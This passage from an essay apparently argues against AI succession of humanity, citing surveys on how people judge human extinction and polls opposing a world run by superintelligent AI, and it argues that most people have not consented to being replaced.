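Most people seem to focus on the deaths when they consider a catastrophe that kills many people. More of them also notice the loss of the future when the scenario involves no deaths or describes the future, though the American result for sterility was not clearly different from the first row. In a smaller group of 71 people committed to preventing such catastrophes, large majorities thought extinction uniquely bad whether or not the question mentioned a wonderful future.

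None of these versions included a successor. People who read about the wonderful future also read that, if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". A defender of the self-knowledge argument could reply that she proposes to prevent this loss, and we can't know from the experiment how many people would have changed their answer if machines had preserved that knowledge and culture.

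Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether it would be good or bad if humans went extinct within the next hundred years. In two American samples and one Chinese one, 66 to 70 per cent said it would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering. The samples were small, from 143 to 251 people, but the answers were strikingly similar in the two countries.

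Surveys about AI come closer to the question of replacement but do not ask it directly. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans. The poll described futures that AI companies would regard as a success and in which nobody dies, yet 59 per cent of respondents rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. These results call for some caution, because ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accused the same firm of designing an earlier AI survey to find messages that would help the Democratic Party.

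Other pollsters have found similar unease. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue. "Replacement" and "extinction" were among the top reasons people gave for not developing it, although many people who worry about AI replacing them are thinking of their jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

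Premise 5 is about permission, so it matters whether people agree to be replaced. A successionist can rightly reply that majorities have often been wrong and that a poll can't establish what is valuable, and the polls would hardly matter if premise 5 were a claim about value. But a surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses, though he may think her reasons are silly and may be right. Most people have not agreed to be replaced, and a majority that did agree couldn't consent for the rest.

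The small minority who think extinction would be good are free to say so and to have no children. If the share in the American samples held nationally, roughly 18 million adults would hold this view. Nearly all of them would no doubt never hurt anyone, but the unilateralist's curse applies if even one is able to act and sure of being right.
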